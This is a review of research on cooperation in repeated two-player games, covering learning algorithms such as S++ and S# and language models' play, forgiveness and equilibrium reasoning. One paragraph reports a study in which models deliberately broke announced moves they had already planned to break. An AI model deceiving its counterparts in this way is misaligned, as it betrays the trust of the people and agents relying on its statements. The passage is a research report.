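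In the 21 no-conflict games, all five algorithms came close to the highest possible payoff of 4, welfare of 8 and fairness of 16.

| No-conflict games | Payoff | Welfare | Fairness | Equilibrium | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 3.99 | 7.97 | 15.91 | 100% | 99.2% |
| CJAL | 3.98 | 7.97 | 15.89 | 100% | 99.0% |
| WoLF-PHC | 3.94 | 7.89 | 15.64 | 100% | 96.4% |
| RegMat | 3.91 | 7.82 | 15.39 | 99.5% | 94.6% |
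| NashQ | 3.98 | 7.97 | 15.91 | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The small differences probably come from a few games. In 15 of the 21, the shared best outcome is the only equilibrium. The other six, including the Stag Hunt, also have a worse equilibrium where play can get stuck. If all of WoLF-PHC's failures were in those six, it missed the best outcome in about one play in eight there, compared with about one in 36 for JAL.

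The 57 conflict games were harder.

| Conflict games | Payoff | Welfare | Fairness | Equilibrium | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 3.01 | 6.06 | 9.00 | 89.8% | 77.8% |
| CJAL | 3.03 | 6.10 | 9.09 | 84.7% | 80.5% |
| WoLF-PHC | 3.04 | 6.06 | 9.05 | 90.5% | 76.4% |
| RegMat | 3.03 | 6.04 | 8.96 | 89.5% | 76.6% |
| NashQ | 3.04 | 6.07 | 9.08 | 87.2% | 77.7% |

The algorithms' differences in payoff, welfare and fairness were not statistically significant. CJAL reached Pareto-optimal outcomes significantly more often than the others, but had the lowest equilibrium rate. NashQ always aims for an equilibrium, but it had the second-lowest rate because its partners didn't necessarily choose the matching actions.

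Albrecht and Ramamoorthy conclude that no algorithm was best overall and that the choice depends on what a team needs. For example, robots that should use similar amounts of energy need fairness, while a trading agent among untrustworthy competitors may prefer the security of an equilibrium. They also observe that an algorithm that does better on one type of solution generally does worse on another.

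The games themselves account for part of that trade-off. In four of the conflict games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is Pareto-dominated. Nine others have only a randomised equilibrium, which gives each player 2.5 on average, and in eight of these another mixture of outcomes is better for both players. Two players who always reached an equilibrium could therefore be Pareto-optimal in at most 45 of the 57 games, or 79%. All five algorithms were within three percentage points of that figure.

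The published results are averages over all the games in each group, so they don't show whether an algorithm that cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma also cooperated in other games. The four games with a Pareto-dominated equilibrium make up only 7% of the average for the conflict group. An algorithm could defect in all four and still have an average close to the others'.

### Twenty-five algorithms on 144 games

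Crandall and colleagues tested a much wider range of algorithms, including some developed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Generous tit-for-tat* copies its partner's last action but sometimes forgives a defection. *Win-stay-lose-shift* repeats its last action after a good result and switches after a bad one. They also tested strategies that had evolved in simulations, which choose actions with probabilities that depend on the last round (Mem-1) or the last two (Mem-2).

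Tit-for-tat needs an action that counts as cooperation, which most of the 78 games don't have. Crandall and colleagues therefore used a generalised version known as Godfather. It plays its part of the Nash bargaining solution and punishes a partner who gains by departing from that solution.

Every algorithm played every other in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The researchers then ranked them on six measures:

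- average payoff over all games and partners
- the share of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any other
- its worst relative result
- how common it became in a simulated population where successful algorithms spread
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament

Each algorithm has 18 ranks, one for each of six measures at each of three lengths. The table shows the average rank at each length and overall, where 1 is the best possible and 25 the worst.

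| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 5.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Mem-1 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Mem-2 | 7.0 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 13.7 |
| WoLF-PHC | 16.7 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 10.2 | 14.0 | 21.7 | 15.3 |
| CJAL | 23.2 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 10.7 | 17.8 | 24.2 | 17.6 |
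| Random choice | 24.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 24.4 |

Strategies known for success in the Prisoner's Dilemma were not consistently effective over the full set of games, which is the most important result for tests of cooperation. They performed fairly well in short games but badly in long ones. At 50,000 rounds, win-stay-lose-shift ranked about as low as an algorithm that chose at random, and it did worse than random choice in both kinds of tournament.

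An algorithm's rank can fall without its payoffs falling, since slower learners may have caught up. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. In an earlier comparison of 16 algorithms on random games, the best and worst differed by only 0.07 in average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. The lead researcher had designed the winning algorithm.

### How S++ works

*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) introduced S++ as an *expert algorithm*. Such an algorithm has a set of ready-made strategies, called experts, and must learn which one to follow with a given partner.

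**1. Build the experts.** S++ uses the game's payoffs to list arrangements the players could follow, each made up of one outcome or two that alternate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, these include mutual cooperation (3 each), taking turns to exploit each other (2.5 each on average) and mutual defection (1 each). A *leader* expert plays its part of an arrangement and punishes a partner who profits by breaking it. A *follower* expert plays its part without punishing. Of the two remaining experts, one chooses the action with the highest worst-case payoff and the other learns a best reply to the partner. The 2014 version builds 12 experts in total for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

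**2. S++ estimates each expert's potential.** A leader's potential is what S++ would earn if the partner gave the best reply. A follower's potential is the value of its arrangement if the partner seems to be keeping to it, and zero otherwise.

**3. Set an aspiration level.** This is the average payoff that S++ treats as achievable. It starts at the highest potential of any expert.

**4. Drop the experts that fall short.** S++ considers only experts whose potential is at least as high as the aspiration level.

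**5. S++ follows one of the remaining experts for a few rounds.** It keeps the expert if the payoff meets the aspiration level. Otherwise, it may choose another at random, and a larger shortfall makes this more likely.

**6. Update the aspiration level and return to step 2.** The new level is λ<sup>m</sup>α + (1 − λ<sup>m</sup>)R, where α is the current aspiration level, R is the average payoff over the last *m* rounds, and λ is a number slightly below 1.

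Suppose the aspiration level is 3 and the partner always defects, so S++ earns about 1 per round. With Crandall's λ of 0.99, the level falls to 2.5 after about 29 rounds, when the leader that proposes taking turns becomes eligible, and to 2 after about 69. S++ thus starts with the plans that aim for the highest payoffs and accepts less only when they fail. If no expert qualifies, it uses the one that learns a best reply, which here is to defect.

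Crandall argues that the early pruning also helps the partner. An algorithm that samples all its experts changes its behaviour so often that a partner can't make sense of it. With fewer experts in use, S++ is easier to predict, so the two can settle on an arrangement sooner.

This also differs from minimising *regret*, the method behind the best poker programs. Regret is how much more a player would have earned with another strategy if the partner's actions had stayed the same. A player who defects against tit-for-tat in all 20 rounds has no regret, because cooperating would have earned less in every round against the same moves. But that player averages 1.2 per round, while one who always cooperates averages 3, because tit-for-tat cooperates in return. The regret-minimising algorithms in the 2018 comparison had mean ranks between 17 and 19.

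### A missing disposition or a missing skill

Win-stay-lose-shift, one of the Prisoner's Dilemma specialists, responds only to its own payoff and ignores its partner's. But a comparison of two games shows that its poor results in other games needn't come from selfishness.

Suppose the rule repeats an action after a payoff of 3 or 4 and switches after 1 or 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies that start by cooperating get 3 each and continue. If one defects by mistake, it gets 4 and keeps defecting, while the other gets 1 and switches to defection. Both then get 2, so both switch back to cooperation. In Battle, two copies that start with the same action both get a low payoff and switch together, and this repeats every round. They average 1.5 each, although taking turns at the two equilibria would give them 3.5. Their payoffs are low because they have no way to choose different actions,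 not because one is exploiting the other. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't require different actions.

Generous tit-for-tat differs because its generalised version has a fair target in every game. It could therefore be called cooperative throughout, yet it ranked 15.3. Crandall and colleagues attribute the poor long-run results of such strategies to a failure to adapt to the partner. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bully doesn't adapt either and ranked 4.8. In Crandall's 2014 definitions, both strategies use the same method of offering an arrangement and punishing departures from it. The only difference is that generous tit-for-tat proposes the Nash bargaining solution, while Bully proposes whatever enforceable arrangement is best for itself.

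Bully probably did well because many of its partners were learners that eventually gave in. It was weak on the worst-case measure, falling to 20th place at 50,000 rounds. All six measures are based on an algorithm's own payoff, so its rank doesn't show whether it cooperated. A ranking by joint payoff could have ordered the algorithms differently.

S++ has the skill that the specialists lack, but whether it cooperates depends on which choice earns it the higher payoff. In Chicken against a copy of itself, it first tries to bully its opponent and turns to fair arrangements when that fails. It learns to give way to Bully and to take the larger share against a weaker learner.

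This behaviour would complicate estimating θ, the weight an agent puts on the other player's payoff. The later version of S++ finds possible arrangements by maximising weighted sums of the two players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, equal weights (θ = 1) lead to mutual cooperation, while a weight of 0.9 on its own payoff and 0.1 on its partner's (θ ≈ 0.11) leads it to exploit the partner. S++ computes both arrangements and keeps whichever earns enough. It could therefore appear to have a θ of 1 in one pairing and 0.11 in another, even though its rule for choosing between arrangements never changes.

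*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and built concern for others into the agent. Its *Bayesian Reciprocator* values its own payoff plus *p* times the other player's, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the other player having the same values. In effect, *p* is a θ that starts at 0.5 and moves towards 1 if the partner seems to be a reciprocator and towards 0 if the partner seems selfish.

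The researchers tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations where the costs, benefits and number of options varied from decision to decision. Classic tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift can't play in this setting because they need two actions, one of them marked as cooperative. With occasional errors and benefits averaging five times the cost, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type once each pair met at least three times. It also outcompeted the classic strategies under nearly all conditions in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the game those strategies are suited to.

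So a conditional weight on the other player's payoff can work across many payoffs, if the agent is also good at inferring what its partner wants. But every decision in the varied test had the same basic form, with one player choosing whether to give something to others, often by lowering its own payoff. Battle and Chicken pose a different problem, because the players choose at the same time and may prefer different equilibria. Concern for each other wouldn't be enough for two reciprocators in Battle to settle which of them should take the 4.

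### Playing with people

S++'s success with other algorithms didn't carry over to people. In a first study, S++ and human partners reached the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30% of rounds across four repeated games. Crandall and colleagues report that people paired with each other did no better, so the low rate reflects the difficulty of the games as much as any weakness of the algorithm.

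The researchers then added *cheap talk*, meaning messages that don't bind the players or directly change their payoffs. The new algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), chooses its actions as S++ does but can also announce its current expert's plan. It might propose a plan, threaten to punish the partner for deviating from it, and later say that it forgives the partner. When the partner proposes a plan, S# gives priority to experts that fit the plan and could meet S#'s aspiration level. It gives less weight to messages from partners who don't follow their own proposals.

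In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game without knowing whether their partner was a person. Letting players exchange non-binding messages from a fixed list doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a human player, although S# sent more threats and hostile messages and people sent more praise.

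Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, and more than a person paired with S#. Even without messages, they did about as well as people did with messages. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study, also stresses that without messages, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people but does much better with another copy of itself.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to loyalty and honesty. Once S# and its partner had cooperated for two rounds in a row, S# rarely stopped cooperating. Many people did stop, and they almost always earned less as a result. A sizeable share of people also broke promises, while S# usually did what it had announced. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest.

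S#'s loyalty comes from its rule for keeping an expert, not from a disposition to cooperate. Once the payoff from mutual cooperation reaches its aspiration level, S# keeps the expert it is using. The same rule would make it equally loyal to an arrangement in which it exploited its partner.

In the final study, the players' payoffs correlated closely with their rate of mutual cooperation (0.91). This supports using payoff as a guide to cooperation in those three games, but Bully's high rank shows that it is not a reliable guide over the full set. The studies of people playing with S# covered only five games, some of which had several moves per round. The researchers chose these games to represent different classes and expect the results to generalise. That is less certain because Camilo Moore and colleagues later found wide differences in human play within classes, although they used different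 classes and their participants played each game only once.

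## Language models in repeated play across six families of games

Unlike the algorithms in those comparisons, a language model has no built-in rule for choosing actions, but a researcher can describe a game to it in words and ask for a choice. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Playing repeated games with large language models* with five models from 2022 and 2023: GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic, and Llama 2 70B from Meta.

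Each prompt gave both players' points for all four outcomes, a record of the earlier rounds, and the total number of rounds, which was ten. The two actions had neutral labels, J and F. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, which removes most random variation. They left out several smaller models that chose the first option more than 95% of the time, whichever option it was.

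### The six families

The families match those of Bruns, who sorts games by the players' payoffs at equilibrium. The table gives an example of each family, with the row player's action and payoff first. The third column counts each player's perspective separately, so it counts most games twice.

| Family | Equilibrium payoffs | Perspectives | Example | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
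| Win–win | 4, 4 | 36 | Concord | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Pareto-dominated | 7 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Unfair | 4, 2 | 19 | Called Bluff | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Cyclic | None | 18 | (unnamed) | 4, 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Biased | 4, 3 | 44 | Battle | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Second-best | 3, 3 | 12 | Deadlock | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

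Two of the families are broader than Akata and colleagues' descriptions of them. They describe biased games as ones in which the players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different options. This description fits at most 8 of the family's 44 perspectives. The other 36 have a single equilibrium, and at least one player has a dominant action, so the players don't need a convention for choosing between equilibria. They also write that both players have a dominant action in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, but this is true only of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. In the other six perspectives, one player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates.

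The number of games is also uncertain. The methods section gives 144, but the reported total of 1,224 plays implies 136, at nine plays per game. The count of plays for every family is a multiple of nine, the number of pairings among three models if each plays both sides and also meets a copy of itself. Five models would have 25 such pairings, and 1,224 is not a multiple of 25. The counts probably come from an earlier version of the study, which tested three models.

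Sorting all 144 perspectives by their equilibria gives the six family sizes implied by the counts, with eight perspectives left over. These eight come from four games whose only equilibrium gives one player 3 and the other 2, with no outcome that both prefer. Bruns puts them in a seventh family, "Sad". One of the four games is a single swap away from the Prisoner's Dilemma in the direction of Deadlock, and would have been a useful control. The models may have played these games anyway, since the statistical tests seem to use 288 observations, twice 144.

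### What the scores measure

A model's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. With ranks as payoffs, that maximum is 4 points per round. The table compares GPT-4, which had the best overall score (0.854), with Llama 2, which had the worst (0.697). The second column shows the average score if both players always keep to an equilibrium. Where a game has two equilibria, the column uses the one with the larger total payoff.

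| Family | Both at equilibrium | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.915 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.571 | 0.871 | 0.731 |
| Unfair | 0.750 | 0.836 | 0.641 |
| Cyclic | 0.625 | 0.806 | 0.634 |
| Biased | 0.875 | 0.798 | 0.632 |
| Second-best | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.486 |

GPT-4 scored lowest in the second-best games, but this doesn't indicate weak play, because two players who keep to the equilibrium in Deadlock get only 3 out of 4 each, or 0.75. GPT-4 did slightly better than that, presumably because some partners chose the wrong action and let it earn 4. Its only large shortfall was in the biased games.

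Careless play also lowers a player's score more in some games than in others. If a player chooses by coin toss each round while the partner keeps to its equilibrium action, the player scores on average 0.875 in Concord (payoffs of 4 or 3), 0.5 in Deadlock (3 or 1) and 0.375 in the Prisoner's Dilemma (2 or 1). A raw score of 0.8 would therefore be poor in Concord but impossible in the Prisoner's Dilemma unless the partner sometimes cooperates.

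The scores suggest that the models did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma family mostly because they cooperated. Akata and colleagues instead conclude that the models do well in games that reward self-interest, especially this family. Across the family's seven perspectives, the average score would be 0.857 if every pair cooperated in every round and 0.571 if every pair defected. The five models averaged 0.818, much closer to the figure for cooperation. If the payoffs were the ranks and every model met every other equally often, both players must have cooperated in at least two-thirds of rounds.

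### A partner who defects once

The researchers then looked more closely at the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. The researchers also added three scripted partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and then cooperated in the other nine.

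When its partner defected only in the first round, GPT-4 cooperated in that round, got nothing, and defected in all nine remaining rounds. The next table compares this response with three others against the same partner.

| Response | Own points | Own score | Partner's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 95 | 0.95 | 5 | 100 |
| Never forgive (GPT-4) | 90 | 0.90 | 10 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 74 | 0.74 | 74 | 148 |
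| Always cooperate | 72 | 0.72 | 82 | 154 |

The less forgiving responses score higher but reduce the pair's combined score, so a high individual score, like Bully's high rank, does not indicate cooperation.

GPT-4 was unforgiving. It played much like *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. The researchers also called it "selfish", which is harder to justify, because in their results it never defected against Llama 2, text-davinci-002, a copy of itself or the unconditional cooperator. It earned 80 points with the unconditional cooperator, although it could have earned 100 by defecting every round. Claude 2 defected against that partner in nine of the ten rounds and earned 98. Over all eight partners, the unconditional defector earned 640 points, Claude 2 631 and GPT-4 581.

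Under most changes to the prompt, GPT-4 still did not return to cooperating after its partner defected. The researchers changed the order and labels of the options, described the payoffs as dollars or coins, added cover stories and explicit goals, and ran longer games. In the tests of labels and units, joint cooperation stayed at 10% or less except in two versions with coins. When the researchers told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round.

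GPT-4 did start cooperating again after a defection, as people do in similar experiments, once it was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The payoffs were the same, so the difference must come from how GPT-4 interpreted the other player's defection.

### Failing to take turns

The second follow-up used a version of the Battle of the Sexes in which the players get 10 and 7 if both choose football, 7 and 10 if both choose ballet, and nothing if they choose differently. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. Akata and colleagues therefore paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred.

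GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so it and the other player coordinated only half the time. It earned 50 points, while taking turns from the start would have earned each player 85. Changing the labels, units and cover story made no difference. When the researchers gradually shifted the payoffs to make the other option more attractive, GPT-4 switched to that option and then chose it every time.

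When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next choice, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5. When it predicted the same moves as an observer of a game between two other players, it was right from round 3. GPT-4 could also give way. Against a partner that always chose GPT-4's less preferred option, it matched the partner's choice in six rounds out of ten.

In a method the researchers call *social chain-of-thought prompting*, the model first predicts what the other player will do and then uses that prediction to choose its own action. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5, and its coordination with the alternating partner rose from 50% to 80%. Two copies of GPT-4 with the prompt coordinated in every round, while two copies without it coordinated in 60% of rounds.

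The failure is weak evidence about how much GPT-4 cares about its partner. If a player knows that its partner will choose ballet, choosing ballet too gives the player 7 instead of 0 and the partner 10 instead of 0. Matching is therefore better for any agent whose weight on the partner's payoff (θ) is above −0.7, so selfish, generous and even mildly spiteful agents would all take turns with this partner. GPT-4 lacked a skill, much as win-stay-lose-shift did in Battle, and the prompt supplied it without changing the payoffs.

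The Prisoner's Dilemma provides more evidence about θ, though it is still limited. With these payoffs, an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate in the last round cooperates only if θ is above 0.25. GPT-4 cooperated to the end with an unconditional cooperator but defected to the end against the partner that had defected once. No fixed θ explains both results, though one that drops after a defection would. But the researchers also found that GPT-4 didn't adjust to the last round at all, so it may have cooperated then because it was continuing its earlier pattern, not to benefit its partner.

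One could describe both results as stubbornness, since GPT-4 kept doing something that no longer suited its partner. This raised its points in one game and lowered them in the other. That difference comes partly from the payoffs and the measure, so it isn't enough on its own to show that GPT-4's disposition changed.

### Playing with people

Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people through Prolific to play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4. About half the prompts used the social chain-of-thought method, and each participant played against the same version of GPT-4 in both games. The instructions said the other player might be a person or an artificial agent, although it was always GPT-4.

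In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the version of GPT-4 that was prompted to predict their moves, and they earned more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's earnings did not clearly change. People were also more likely to think that the predicting version was human. The prompt therefore helped GPT-4 with people, whose play is less regular, as well as with one scripted pattern. The trial had no pairs of people, so it can't show how either version compares with a human partner.

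### Forgiveness in newer models

Later studies tested newer models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, and several found forgiving strategies. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times per situation. From the answers, they could work out how the model would play against any partner.

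Their results make it possible to predict how each model would treat a partner that defects once and then always cooperates. The first column below shows how often a model cooperates right after its partner exploits it. If it retaliates instead, the second column shows how often it cooperates in the next round, after defecting against a partner that cooperated.

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting the partner |
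|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% |

Like GPT-4, GPT-4o would never return to cooperation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost never return. Claude Sonnet 4 would retaliate once and then cooperate, as tit-for-tat would against this partner. GPT-5 would have about an even chance of returning to cooperation after each round of retaliation. Permanent retaliation is therefore not common to all language models, but it persisted after GPT-4.

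For some models, these strategies depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The original prompt said that the game would last "several rounds". When Pal and colleagues replaced this with a stated probability that the game would end after each round, Llama switched to grim trigger, even when that probability was only 1%. Claude kept the same strategy at every probability they tried, up to 50%. Adding one sentence that asked the models to maximise their own points made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost unconditionally. Adding a sentence about fair outcomes made all five models forgiving.

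Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for ten rounds. All five cooperated in every round when they didn't know which round would be last. When the models knew that round ten was the last, only GPT-5 defected, and only in that round. These games can't test forgiveness, because no model defected before the last round.

Affonso, whose prompts follow the format of Akata and colleagues, measured how often newer models cooperate in the round after an opponent defects. The rate was 0.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso calls these models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger, but tit-for-tat also defects in the round after a defection, so a rate near zero fits both strategies. Distinguishing them requires a partner that returns to cooperating, as in Akata and colleagues' experiment. The most puzzling result is that Llama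 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the same model always cooperated after mutual cooperation.

A model that retaliates against a defecting partner can look uncooperative itself. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated with each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When any of them played a model with 8 billion parameters, which usually defected, both ended up defecting. A test that used only the small model as a partner would not have shown that the larger models can cooperate.

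### Coordination and consistency in newer models

There is less evidence on turn-taking. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were at least as cooperative as a typical person over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but says "the picture reverses" in coordination games. The coordination results come from Akata and colleagues, so the textbook adds no new test of coordination.

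*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) includes a new test of ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes. Results varied by model and by the language of the prompt much more than they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairs that could exchange messages coordinated better in the Prisoner's Dilemma but worse in the Battle of the Sexes than pairs that couldn't. The Battle of the Sexes result is less certain because the researchers ran fewer trials of that game to save computing costs. Still, it suggests that the difficulty persisted in models after GPT-4, and that discussing the conflict doesn't ensure that a model can predict its partner's next move.

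None of these newer studies repeats the comparison across all six families, so it is unknown whether the original pattern of scores would hold for current models. Two studies with fewer games offer evidence on whether a model behaves consistently from one game to another. In *When Agents Lie*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, three models announced their moves before playing in six repeated games. The same model could follow its announcements every time in one game and break them almost every time in another. Most of the broken announcements were deliberate, since the model had already written the different move in its private plan. A single honesty score would describe such a model badly, but the variation doesn't rule out a stable disposition, because the gain from lying differs between games.

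*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tracked cooperation round by round for four models in four repeated games. Play followed a similar course whether or not the models could exchange messages, which the researchers take as evidence that the structure of the game drives much of the behaviour. But they compared each model with itself in the same games, so the similarity could equally come from tendencies the model shows in every game.

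## Language models asked to find the equilibria of all 144 games

A language model that fails to cooperate may have misread the payoffs, or it may have understood them and still chosen not to cooperate. It is often impossible to tell which from its moves alone. *TMGBench* separates these explanations by having the model predict, as an observer rather than a player, where two self-interested players would end up in each game.

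The test uses all 144 tables in Robinson and Goforth's grid. These include each asymmetric game and its mirror image, so the researchers could check whether a model's answers are consistent.

### Tables and stories

Each plain task gives the payoffs of players A and B as ranks from 1 to 4 and specifies that both want to maximise their own payoff. The correct answer lists every equilibrium in which neither player randomises, or nothing if there is none.

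Models may know the classic games from their training data, so the researchers also had GPT-4o write five stories for each table, 720 in all. For each story, they gave it the payoffs and one of 20 topics, such as business or law. A person checked each draft for contradictions, and GPT-4o revised those that failed. If a story still had serious problems after several rounds, they could discard it and start again.

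These checks missed problems in the published example, a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sarah owns a small coffee shop and decides whether to lower her prices, while Mark decides whether to expand his chain into her area. The story gives the intended ranks, but the accompanying list of preferences swaps two of Sarah's. With the swap, she has no dominant action and the game has a different equilibrium. The story is also odd, because if Sarah keeps her prices steady, she does better when Mark expands than when he stays away. A model that relied on common sense about coffee shops could get this game wrong.

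### Accuracy, inconsistency and bias

Each model answered every plain table four times, for a total of 576 answers. TMGBench scores them in three ways.

- **Perfect accuracy** is the share of answers that are exactly right. Naming only one of two equilibria counts as wrong.
- **Inconsistency** is the average of (f − s)², where f is the share of the model's answers that include an outcome, and s is 1 if that outcome is an equilibrium and 0 if not.
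- **Bias** is the average of (f − f′)², where f′ is the share of answers that include the matching outcome when the players are exchanged.

Both averages cover the four outcomes of all 144 tables. The bias measure works because swapping the players doesn't change the game, so a consistent reasoner gives mirrored answers to mirrored tables. But low bias doesn't show skill, since a model that always gave an empty answer would have zero bias and be right only on the 18 tables without an equilibrium, an accuracy of 12.5%.

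### A mirrored pair

The next two tables show the same game with the players exchanged. A's payoff comes first, and asterisks mark the outcomes that GPT-4o-mini named as equilibria.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 3, 1 | 1, 4 * |
| **A2** | 2, 3 * | 4, 2 |

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 2, 4 * | 4, 1 |
| **A2** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 * |

The game has no equilibrium. In the first table, A would move from (1, 4) to (4, 2), B would then move to (2, 3), A to (3, 1), and B back to (1, 4). The correct answer to both tables is therefore an empty list.

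GPT-4o-mini was wrong about two of the four outcomes in each table, which gives an inconsistency of 0.5. To be consistent with its first answer, it should have named (4, 1) and (3, 2) in the second table. It named the other two outcomes, so all four comparisons fail and the bias is 1, the maximum.

The researchers found this pattern in GPT models' answers across the games without an equilibrium and thought it strange. In both tables, GPT-4o-mini named the outcomes that B has no reason to leave and ignored whether A would leave them, which would explain the pattern. In its second answer, it wrote that A's best reply to B1 was A2, then listed (A1, B1) as an equilibrium. Changing which player came first in the prompt made little difference.

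### How the models did

The table below shows accuracy for direct answers and for answers after step-by-step reasoning. It shows inconsistency and bias only for step-by-step reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, step by step | Inconsistency | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.1 | 98.8 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 98.8 | 97.7 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
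| o3-mini | 93.4 | 93.2 | 2.17 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.8 | 86.1 | 3.31 | 6.55 |
| GPT-4o | 52.1 | 80.4 | 3.78 | 7.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4 | 79.7 | 7.13 | 14.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 74.0 | 4.38 | 8.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0 | 54.3 | 15.32 | 26.63 |

The prompt made little difference to the top three models, probably because they reason before answering anyway. The others needed the extra steps. Naming one outcome at random would be right 19% of the time, and two models did worse than that when they answered directly.

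Bias is close to twice the inconsistency for almost every model. This follows from the formulas when a model's errors in a table and its mirror image don't match, because the squared errors from both tables then add up. Random slips and a habit of checking only player B, as in the pair above, both produce this ratio, so the bias figure alone can't distinguish carelessness from a preference for one player's point of view.

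Accuracy also depended on the number of equilibria. The researchers tried a second prompt that asked the model to reason from each player's perspective in turn.

| Model and prompt | No equilibrium | One equilibrium | Two equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 35% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, both perspectives | 43% | 95% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 86% | 89% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both perspectives | 68% | 92% | 47% |

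The wording of the question may explain some of the low scores. In the published prompt for the nested tasks, the instruction is to give the "most possible" combinations of actions, or an empty answer if all are equally likely. GPT-4o-mini's replies suggest that the plain tasks had similar wording. In the Stag Hunt, a model could reasonably answer that the better equilibrium is more likely, but the test counts that as wrong. The empty answer is also questionable in games without a pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium of the first mirrored table, A chooses A2 with probability 3/4, and B chooses B1 with the same probability. The outcome (2, 3) then has a probability of 9/16, so the four combinations are far from equally likely.

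### Stories, chains and nested games

Several models that had done fairly well on plain tables did worse when the games were presented as stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in games without an equilibrium fell to less than a quarter of its level on plain tables, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in games with two equilibria fell to less than a third. Results could also vary widely between stories based on the same table. Poor stories may account for part of the drop, since the published example has flaws.

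The researchers also combined stories into longer tasks. In sequential tasks the model solves 3, 5 or 10 games in a row, and in parallel tasks it solves them all at once. The model fails the whole task if it gets one answer wrong. GPT-4o succeeded in 50% of sequential and 35% of parallel tasks, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini succeeded in 67% and 60%.

Much of this drop comes from the scoring. A model with a 93% chance of solving each game would solve every game in a set 80% of the time for sets of 3, 70% for sets of 5 and 48% for sets of 10, an average of 66%. So o1-mini's sequential result doesn't show that chaining made the individual games harder.

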